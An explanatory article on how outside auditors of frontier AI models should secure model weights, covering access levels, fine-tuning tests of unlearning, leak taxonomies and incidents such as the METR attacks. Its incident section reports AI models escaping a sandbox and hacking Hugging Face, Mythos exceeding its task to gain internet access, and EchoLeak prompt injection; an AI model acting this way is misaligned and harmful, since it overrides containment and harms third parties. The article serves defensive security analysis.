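# Security duties of outside auditors who hold frontier AI model weights

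## What is an auditor given, and why might it need the weights?

A frontier AI audit is an examination of a highly capable AI model, or of the developer that trained it, by an outside organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". The access developers give varies widely between audits. Some auditors can only send the model prompts and read its replies. Others can also see internal documents or alter the model for a test. The most sensitive thing a developer could hand over is the model's weights, and much of the argument about auditors' security depends on whether auditors need them.

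### Weights

A large language model consists of a design (its architecture) and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the design combines to turn a prompt into a reply. Training produces the weights. An algorithm predicts each next word fragment in an enormous amount of text and, after every batch, shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have predicted better. What the model has learned about French grammar or virology is somewhere in the weights, but nobody can look it up by topic.

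Customers can use a closed model only through an interface that the developer controls, while the weights stay private. If such a model had one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the file would be about two terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. Running the model also requires a cluster of specialised chips and knowledge of the architecture, but a thief who has these as well as the weights can go on using it indefinitely.

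A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the thief can copy the file at will and run it without contacting the developer's servers.

A thief can also get around the model's safeguards. Some of these, such as filters on prompts and replies, account monitoring and usage limits, run on the developer's machines, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a thief can use stolen weights without them. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, can remove that refusal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites four papers in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

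### Who the auditors are

The few organisations that audit frontier AI include nonprofits, companies and government institutes. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, both began as nonprofits. Commercial firms compete for the same work, including Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity tests, and Faculty, a British AI company now owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

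Brundage and colleagues expect law firms, accountants and penetration testers (firms that break into clients' systems on request) to take part in audits, often as subcontractors. This variety matters because a government laboratory, a large consultancy and a young nonprofit start with very different levels of security. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and several co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so some of the people arguing for deeper access would receive it.

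### Three levels of access

Until recently, developers and auditors had no shared vocabulary for what an auditor gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed one with three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time.

At AL1 the auditor has black-box access, meaning it can send prompts and see outputs. It can also query earlier versions of the model and a "helpful-only" version that never went through refusal training, read the model's intermediate reasoning, and switch the filters on and off. It learns which dual-use topics the training data included and which the developer left out. The auditor has at least 20 business days for this work. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to reveal obvious vulnerabilities and little more.

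AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets the auditor fine-tune the model on data it chooses, change how the model picks each word, and read the probability the model assigns to each word of its output. With those probabilities, the auditor can get steadier measurements from fewer samples. They may also show that the model gives the right answer to a question a higher probability than the wrong ones, even when it outputs a wrong one.

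At AL3, the auditor gets white-box access. It can read and change activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing a reply) and read gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter the result. It can also fine-tune the model towards any objective it can write down, test the filters separately from the model, and study detailed records of training data and internal evaluations. All of this should take longer than 20 business days.

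In practice, auditors' access fell well short of the scheme. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. They also report that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, though they consider AL2 "clearly within reach".

### Custody, access and secrets

"Giving an auditor the weights" can mean several things, and the risks are not the same.

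An auditor has custody when it controls a stored copy of the weights. Protecting that copy from theft then depends on the auditor's own network, staff and buildings. An auditor has access without custody when it runs tests on a copy that the developer controls, such as through an interface on the developer's servers. An intruder who took over the auditor's account could misuse the model and perhaps extract something from it, but would not find the weights on the auditor's disk.

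Casper and colleagues tabulate the access needed for ten ways of testing a model, from plain test questions to fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms. All ten are possible under "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy the parameters. Copying the parameters is the only item in the table that requires unrestricted access. So on their account, an auditor can in principle run all the same tests without holding the weights, though they describe designing interfaces that are flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once as an open research problem.

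The access levels do not settle who holds the weights. Hurel and colleagues read AL3 as including full access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues instead list activations, gradients and fine-tuning, and note that an interface can provide these while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A contract that provides for "AL3" access should therefore specify who holds the weights.

Trade secrets are a separate category that includes the architecture, the training recipe, the composition of the data and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues call access to this material "outside-the-box" access, and an auditor can receive much of it without receiving the weights. Securing the weight file does not protect this information, because people can remember it. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could inadvertently pass tacit knowledge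 between them. An auditor may also be able to infer undisclosed secrets, since output probabilities can reveal some of the model's internal dimensions.

### Testing whether knowledge is gone

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model announces that it has removed the model's hazardous biology knowledge, and an auditor has to check the claim. The usual technique is machine unlearning, which is further training that lowers performance on a chosen topic and is meant to leave performance on everything else unchanged.

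1. The auditor asks questions. A common choice is WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology with four options each, so that guessing scores about 25%. The model scores 26%. That result fits a model which no longer contains the knowledge. It fits equally well a model in which the knowledge remains but the unlearning has blocked its way to the output.
2. The auditor tries harder prompts: rewordings, role-play, strings of characters that a search algorithm has found. One success refutes the developer. A failure proves much less, because the auditor can try only a sliver of the possible prompts. As Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, observe, there are vastly more prompts of 20 tokens (word fragments) than particles in the known universe.
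3. The auditor fine-tunes the model briefly on biology texts and asks the test questions again. If the knowledge were absent, the model would have to learn it from those few texts. If the score leaps back to where it stood before the unlearning, the likelier explanation is that the knowledge never left.

Step 3 needs a control, because fine-tuning on texts that contain the answers would teach the model those answers again. The auditor should keep the test questions and their answers out of the training material and, ideally, run the same fine-tuning on a comparable model that never learned the subject.

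Che and colleagues compared these approaches. They applied eight unlearning methods to the biology knowledge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. Several snapshots from each method, plus one published model, gave them 65 models to test. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six tampering with the model's activations or weights. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and for the best snapshot from four of the methods.

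| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting had the highest overall unlearning score in the study, and an auditor limited to prompts would have passed it, because the best of five prompt attacks raised the model's score on the unlearned knowledge by only two percentage points. The best tampering attack raised it by forty. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, and it never took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. Against six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood fine-tuning,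 but its models could barely produce fluent text, so its resistance has little value.

All 65 models descend from one small model, and nobody has published the same comparison on a closed model of a trillion parameters. However, later work on other methods and on a second small model, Zephyr-7B, supports the same conclusion. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a new unlearning method and reports that neither it nor the older methods tested withstood fine-tuning.

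Two further results suggest that the auditor must be free to choose both the training data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some unlearned models took longer to relearn hazardous biology, but only at low learning rates. When the experimenters tried a wide enough range of rates, no method prevented relearning. A fine-tuning service with one fixed rate could therefore let a model pass when it should fail. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery after fine-tuning on a small number of samples from the removed topic or closely related to it, and none after fine-tuning on unrelated text. The auditor therefore has to bring relevant biology material, some of it possibly hazardous, and the developer must not filter it out.

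Unlearning may improve. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a method to address this weakness, but cautions practitioners against treating unlearning as a complete safety guarantee. A better method would make the audit harder, since a model that doesn't relearn the removed knowledge in a hundred training steps might still do so in a thousand.

AL2 includes fine-tuning on custom data, so the central test in a knowledge-removal audit does not require full white-box access, let alone custody. Deeper access adds another kind of evidence. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how strongly a model's prediction error on a given body of text responds to each parameter, and compare the pattern before and after unlearning. They do this for the target topic, for neighbouring material that the model should keep, and for general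 text. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the 12 methods shifted the pattern for the target topic by less than 0.1%. RMU shifted it by about 7%, but also shifted the pattern for neighbouring material by 6%. A large shift is evidence that something changed inside the model, but, as Ataee and Triantafillou stress, it does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

To repeat that measurement, an auditor needs gradients, which require AL3 access. The auditor also needs the model from before the unlearning, which still has the hazardous knowledge.

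### The case against black-box audits

The general argument behind this comes from Casper and colleagues. When they wrote, voluntary outside audits of leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on prompts and outputs. They start from the fact that there are too many possible prompts for an auditor to try them all. Each auditor therefore relies on hunches about which prompts matter, and some failures occur on prompts nobody thinks to try. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and ordinary test questions will almost never contain that trigger.

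An auditor with black-box access also cannot tell which component produced a result. If the trillion-parameter model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, the cause could be a filter, refusal training or a lack of relevant knowledge. Results also depend on how the auditor phrases its questions, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. When the auditor does find a failure, it learns little about the cause, so the developer can do little except train on the bad example without knowing whether that fixes the flaw.

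White-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, gives an auditor more kinds of evidence. The auditor can use gradients to search for harmful prompts instead of relying on trial and error. It can attack the activations directly to find failures that prompts seldom reach, and fine-tune the model to expose dormant abilities. It can also use probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations. If no probe can find a distinction inside the model, the model is less likely to act on that distinction. The developer's documents also help, because a good fine-tuning set-up can take weeks or months to build and the developer already has one.

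Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret their results otherwise, and that auditors should get more access when an audit requires more scrutiny.

The argument has weaknesses, some of which its proponents concede. Prompts written by people remain among the most effective attacks on language models, and methods for reading a model's internals are still immature. AL1, as Charnock and colleagues later defined it, also addresses part of the complaint. An auditor who can switch off the filters and query a version without refusal training can rule out two of the three explanations for a declined question, but still cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has knowledge that its answers don't reveal.

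Fine-tuning attacks can be informative even for a closed model, whose customers cannot rewrite its weights, because they give a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract. Che and colleagues found that the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of their 65 models, and at least as well as a confidential attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. The estimate can be far too cautious, as the gap between 28% and 66% for Representation Rerouting suggests. How much access the auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. Prompts can test reasonably well whether customers can extract certain knowledge from the model, but not whether the knowledge is gone or whether a stolen copy would be harmless.

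### Levels of assurance

A trustworthy audit requires more than access, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The audit covers the whole company, including its unreleased models, computing hardware and decision-making. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access to models | What the audit can still miss |
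|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box, plus the model's raw scores for each possible next word | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box, with safeguards removable | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box, for all models | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
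| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of weights, training data and hardware | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The AAL numbers do not match those of the access levels. For example, AAL-1 includes raw scores for the next word, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box. After a few weeks of questioning the trillion-parameter model, an AAL-1 auditor could report that it had found no sign of hazardous biology knowledge. An auditor trying to restore that knowledge would need something closer to AAL-2. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

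Brundage and colleagues say access at every level should be "deep enough to assure auditors and other stakeholders, secure enough to reassure auditees". These aims conflict, because every outsider with deep access gives thieves another way in. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Charnock and colleagues warn that the activations and gradients that make a white-box test informative could also help someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Like Casper and colleagues, they believe that technical, physical and legal safeguards can contain such risks.

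If step 3 of the knowledge-removal audit succeeds, the auditor will have a version of the model with its hazardous biology knowledge restored, and a record of the data and settings that restored it. The developer needs these results, but a thief would want them too, and they exist only because the audit was thorough.

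## How can an audit leak a model, and what has happened so far?

An audit can leak more than the weight file. Auditors also hold passwords, see internal documents, write reports on a model's weak points and sometimes alter the model, and a thief could use any of these. In their report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. They developed the list through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consultations with individual experts. The 39 experts who contributed included engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI developers.

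The taxonomy reflects expert opinion and contains no estimate of how often each kind of leak happens. Google, which has an interest in how much access auditors get, supported the project. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples do not necessarily come from audits. The last column of the table applies their categories to the audit of the trillion-parameter model.

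| Risk | Meaning | Possible form in the biology audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An attacker obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's outputs | An intruder copies the weights from the auditor's server |
| Capability reconstruction | An outsider learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | A former employee of the auditor describes the training data to a rival developer |
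| Model manipulation | An attacker alters the model so that it no longer behaves as the developer intended | An intruder uses the auditor's fine-tuning access to plant a backdoor |
| Safety bypass | An attacker gets round the safeguards with crafted inputs | Criminals obtain the prompts that worked for the auditor |
| Accidental exposure | Staff reveal sensitive material by mistake | The auditor leaves the model with restored knowledge in a public cloud folder |
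| Credential compromise | An attacker obtains an authorised user's passwords or keys | A thief queries the version without refusal training from the auditor's account |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period and an attacker exploits it | The auditor's account still works months after the audit |

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible result of the other seven.

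### Which kinds of access are riskiest

Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, in their Access–Risk Matrix. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps but is not the main route, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. These are their ratings for three kinds of access, with a dash where they consider the combination not applicable.

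| Risk | Sending prompts | Reading internals, including weights | Changing internals, including by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
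| Access persistence | Medium | – | High |

Theft and accidental exposure are the highest-rated risks when an auditor can read the weights. An intruder or a dishonest employee could copy them, and a careless employee could leave them in badly configured cloud storage. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because it lets an attacker tamper directly with the model's behaviour.

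The ratings do not measure how likely a leak is or how much harm it would do. For example, permission to change a model's internals gets only a medium rating for theft, but the thief would be taking weights from which someone has already removed the safety training, and these could be more useful to a criminal than the originals. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them as evidence accumulates.

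The main test in the biology audit is fine-tuning, which belongs in the riskiest column. That column covers both auditors who edit a stored copy of the weights and auditors who send training examples to the developer's servers. In the second case, if the developer keeps the fine-tuned copy separate from the one its customers use, an intruder in the auditor's account could tamper only with a test copy. The risk of manipulation is then much lower than the rating, although the intruder could still query a model whose hazardous knowledge the auditor has restored.

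The matrix also poorly fits auditors that hold a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues give no persistence rating for reading a model's internals, but an auditor that never deletes its copy keeps its access indefinitely. They do propose contracts that require auditors to destroy data, as a measure against theft.

### Weights that recipients passed on

The best-known leak of weights through outsiders happened in early 2023. Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its new language model, LLaMA. According to CyberScoop, Meta said it would approve applicants case by case. The following month, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. Vice described this as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its practice of sharing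 models with researchers.

That June, two US senators wrote to Meta that its vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (quoted in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure and blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection. Meta did not mean to publish the model this way, but whoever posted the link presumably meant to share it, and Meta had no technical means of stopping a recipient from passing on the files. The case therefore also shows how one person's deliberate leak could defeat a system based on approving recipients.

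In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and users speculated that it came from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly" to some customers. Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder.

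The leaked version was watermarked and quantised. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise a copy, but it does not stop anyone from running the model. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two bytes would shrink the trillion-parameter model from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes, making it easier to steal, and it might work almost as well. The Decoder reported that the leaked model, even when quantised, beat Mistral's strongest commercial model in some tests.

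In both cases the developer had given complete copies of the model to people outside the company, and one leaked copy was enough to make it public. These cases are weak evidence of how often a modern audit would leak. A developer would presumably give a frontier model to only one or two auditors, on much stricter terms than Meta or Mistral imposed. The recipients were also not auditors in the usual sense. The LLaMA recipients came closest, because Meta said it shared such models partly so that researchers could help evaluate them.

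### Copying a model through its outputs

An attacker can also imitate a model without obtaining the weight file. In distillation, a company sends a model many prompts and trains another model on the replies. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues count distillation as a form of model theft, but note that the allegation concerns misuse of OpenAI's interface, not illegal access to it.

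In July 2026, senior US officials described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing". They were mainly concerned about Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. As Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) points out, it is unclear how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work.

An auditor's account could be more useful for distillation than a customer's. Even at AL1, it gives access to the model's intermediate reasoning and the helpful-only version. At AL2, it also provides word probabilities, which can teach an imitator more than the chosen words alone. Auditors also have legitimate reasons to send unusually large numbers of prompts, so a thief using an auditor's account might not stand out.

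An interface can also reveal some of the weights. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which demonstrated this on models in commercial use. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal values by a fixed table of weights to get one score for every possible next word fragment. There are far more scores than internal values, so the scores follow patterns that depend on the table. With enough scores, a researcher can work out the table's width and much of its contents.

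This recovers only a small part of the model, which a thief could not run on its own. But the example shows why developers hesitate to release exact probabilities, which are among the first things auditors ask for beyond plain text.

### An insider who took secrets

Hurel and colleagues use the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, as an example of capability reconstruction. Ding took secrets about Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI, but he did not take model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he uploaded more than two thousand pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while still working at Google. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of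 one Chinese company and began founding another.

Hurel and colleagues wrote before the case ended. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, but the trade-secret convictions stood. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government.

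On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought this did not reflect the seriousness of the offence, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026) reports.

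The Ding case did not involve an auditor, but an embedded evaluator might have similar opportunities. Google had given Ding access to confidential material for his work, and he copied it over roughly a year without needing a stolen password. Checking who logs in does little to stop someone with a valid login. Prosecutors also alleged that Ding had an intern use his staff badge while Ding was in China, so that he would seem to be at the office.

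It is less clear whether anyone could have used the documents to build a competing system. Hurel and colleagues say the available details are not enough to determine whether the theft led to full replication of a model.

### Tampering with a model or its safeguards

There is little evidence that attackers have manipulated models through auditors. Hurel and colleagues' main example is WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023. Its maker said he had fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available six-billion-parameter model, on malicious material, especially data about malware. Nobody broke into a developer's systems or altered a product that customers were using. WormGPT shows what someone can do with a copy of the weights, but it is not evidence that attackers have tampered with a closed model through an outsider's account.

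Hurel and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of safety bypass. Security researchers found this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could follow them when it processed the email and leak private data. An auditor could face a similar problem if it let AI agents with access to confidential files read material from the internet.

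The auditor's own results are a more direct danger. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem, and sometimes afterwards if the fix was narrow. The biology audit's record of how to restore the removed knowledge is just as sensitive. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data, although they consider access to such data one of the less risky kinds overall.

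### Access that reached the wrong people

Attackers can sometimes get a company's data through another firm that has access to it. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that thieves had stolen the digital tokens that connected Drift, a sales chatbot, to its business customers' Salesforce accounts. The tokens let the thieves take large amounts of data from those accounts. The company behind Drift said the thieves were looking for more passwords and keys. An auditor with standing access to several developers' systems could be a similar target.

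Hurel and colleagues report no comparable case of access persistence. They cite a contractor of the AI developer Anthropic that left a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to the public. This case fits accidental exposure better than access persistence, and there is no evidence that anyone used the folder maliciously.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, but did not confirm how the group got in. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the contractor's environment. The reports describe people using the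 model, not obtaining its weights, and they do not describe the contractor as an auditor.

### METR's two incidents

The most detailed public account of attacks on an AI auditor is by METR (2026), which disclosed on 31 August 2026 that it had been targeted in two incidents earlier that year. METR investigated with outside security consultants and concluded that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either case. It still considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

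METR separates its data by sensitivity. Researchers can work fairly freely with public models and their access keys. METR keeps tighter control over outputs from unreleased models, models' hidden reasoning, and access keys for models that are unreleased or lack their usual safeguards. It treats developers' secrets, including details of architecture and training, release dates and internal incidents, as the most sensitive.

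In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The agents' control panel, largely written by AI, was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the panel open to the internet for several days. The server contained an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model through a particular account, in this case METR's account for public models.

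METR suspects the attacker found the panel while searching new websites for exposed keys. The attacker got an agent to reveal the key, set up a way to return to the server, and used the key over three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR the credits.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its evaluations routinely use models heavily, and its staff were used to error messages about exceeding usage limits, many of which did not reflect high usage. The internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that had hit those limits. METR was not paying for the credits, so its spending had no natural ceiling. It also could not set a limit on this kind of key.

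Once METR realised the extra usage was not from an evaluation, it traced the problem to the personal server, revoked all of the researcher's access and replaced the exposed credentials. It also told the AI company concerned. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and looked for other signs of intrusion. METR found no compromise beyond the one key. It has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on equipment it does not own, begun reviewing apps before researchers make them public, and added spending alerts where it can.

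The thief therefore got a large amount of free computing, but only on models that anyone could pay to use. If the server had contained a key to an unreleased model without safeguards, the same mistakes could have given the thief access to it for weeks. METR's monitoring did not catch the theft in time, but keeping sensitive access separate limited the damage.

The second incident began in early May, when someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The attackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, and tried to get into accounts and trick staff into revealing their credentials.

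Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed confidential data through its public viewer for evaluation transcripts. The viewer included a way to query a database. Queries should have returned only public data, but a bug made it possible for a capable attacker to reach unpublished results. The database should have contained results only from public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive model outputs.

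An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which took the query service offline and paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same service in passing, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to exploit the bug, identify the right records and download them without triggering any error messages.

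After the warning, METR shut down nearly all its public services and staff access to sensitive data while it investigated. A few days later, it put the vulnerable service back online without noticing the bug, though the attackers did not return to it. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a security lead and extended its monitoring.

METR's finding that no sensitive data escaped is credible but not certain, because it depends partly on what METR had recorded. METR expanded its logging of database queries and model usage after the incidents, so its earlier records may have had gaps. METR showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. Neither incident involved model weights.

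### Keeping the model in

An auditor who runs a model also has to contain it, especially if the model can write code and use tools. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests to measure their abilities.

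The models were running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (2026) reports that they exploited a flaw in another company's software to get online. They then attacked Hugging Face to find secret information that could help them in the evaluation. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and company credentials. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not yet know whether the intrusion had compromised customers' or partners' data.

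OpenAI ran this test itself, so the incident was not an auditor's failure. It matters for auditors because some of them also test models' hacking abilities and may need versions with fewer safeguards. METR said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

Anthropic had seen a related problem with an early version of Mythos. A researcher asked the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message. Mythos did so, then went beyond the request and gained broad internet access. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model will stop after completing its task, or that a sandbox that contained earlier models will contain a stronger one.

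The biology audit should be easier to contain. The auditor needs to ask questions and fine-tune the model, neither of which requires giving the model tools or an internet connection. A test of hacking ability is harder to contain because the auditor has to give the model something to attack. If the auditor also stored the weights on the same network, a model that escaped the sandbox might be able to reach its own weight file.

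### Has anyone stolen weights from an auditor?

No theft of model weights from an audit firm appears to have been publicly reported. The table lists the main cases in which a model, a credential or a developer's information leaked or could have leaked. It omits WormGPT, whose maker started from a public model, and EchoLeak, which exposed a flaw in an office product.

| Case | What escaped | Was an auditor involved? |
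|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Not an audit firm; Meta had shared them with approved researchers |
| Mistral's older model, 2024 | Weights, in compressed form | No; a customer's employee leaked them |
| Partial extraction, 2024 | A small part of the weights, in a research demonstration | No |
| Ding's thefts from Google, 2022–23 | Information about chips and data centres | No; he was an employee |
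| DeepSeek's alleged distillation | Model outputs | No |
| Drift, 2025 | Credentials, then business customers' data | No; it was a software supplier |
| Anthropic contractor's open folder | Information about fine-tuning | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model, according to press reports | None reported |
| METR, March 2026 | A credential for public models | Yes |
| METR, May 2026 | Nothing, as far as METR could establish | Yes |
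| OpenAI's test and Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face's data and credentials | No; OpenAI ran the test |

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that auditors can keep weights safe, mainly because auditors have held so few. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no auditor that had piloted even white-box access to a closed model. Audits conducted through a developer's interface cannot show how well an auditor would protect weights.

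Even a few dozen audits in which the auditor held the weights and no theft occurred would leave considerable uncertainty about the risk. If each audit independently carried a 10% chance of theft, the chance of 30 audits without a theft would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. A clean record of 30 would therefore be reasonable evidence against a risk above 10%. It could not rule out a risk of 5%, which would produce such a record about one time in five and would still be high for a file that could cause serious harm if stolen.

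This calculation also assumes that someone would notice every theft and make it public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an auditor might see no obvious sign of a theft. METR took weeks to notice unauthorised usage worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hurel and colleagues say that disclosure of incidents involving frontier models remains limited and that there is no comprehensive framework for reporting them publicly. METR published its account about five months after the March theft, and other auditors may have had incidents they never disclosed.

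## How secure would an auditor have to be?

An attacker who wants a model can steal it from anyone who has a copy. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model guards the weights closely and the auditor keeps a second copy on an ordinary office server, a sensible attacker will target the auditor's server. An auditor with custody therefore has to protect the weights at least as well as the developer does, a requirement called the parity principle.

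Ordinary security advice implies that an auditor who holds a model's weights should be as secure as the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, including finding a less secure copy and going through a vendor with access to information. RAND recommends that developers who want to stop organised criminals make their supply chain as secure as they are. RAND wrote the report for developers and set no rules for auditors, but an auditor with a copy of the weights is in much the same position as such a vendor.

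An auditor as secure as the developer would not be the easier target, but giving it the weights would still add risk. If each had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them lost the weights would be 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

A developer has to keep a commercial model online for its customers, and RAND points out that this limits how far the developer can isolate it. An auditor has the advantage of not serving customers, so it could keep its copy on machines with no internet connection. A small auditor might therefore match the developer's security on one isolated cluster without making its whole organisation as secure.

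### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale lets developers and auditors specify how much protection they mean. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. They defined a security level (SL) for each group and listed the measures they considered the minimum for stopping that group. Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it.

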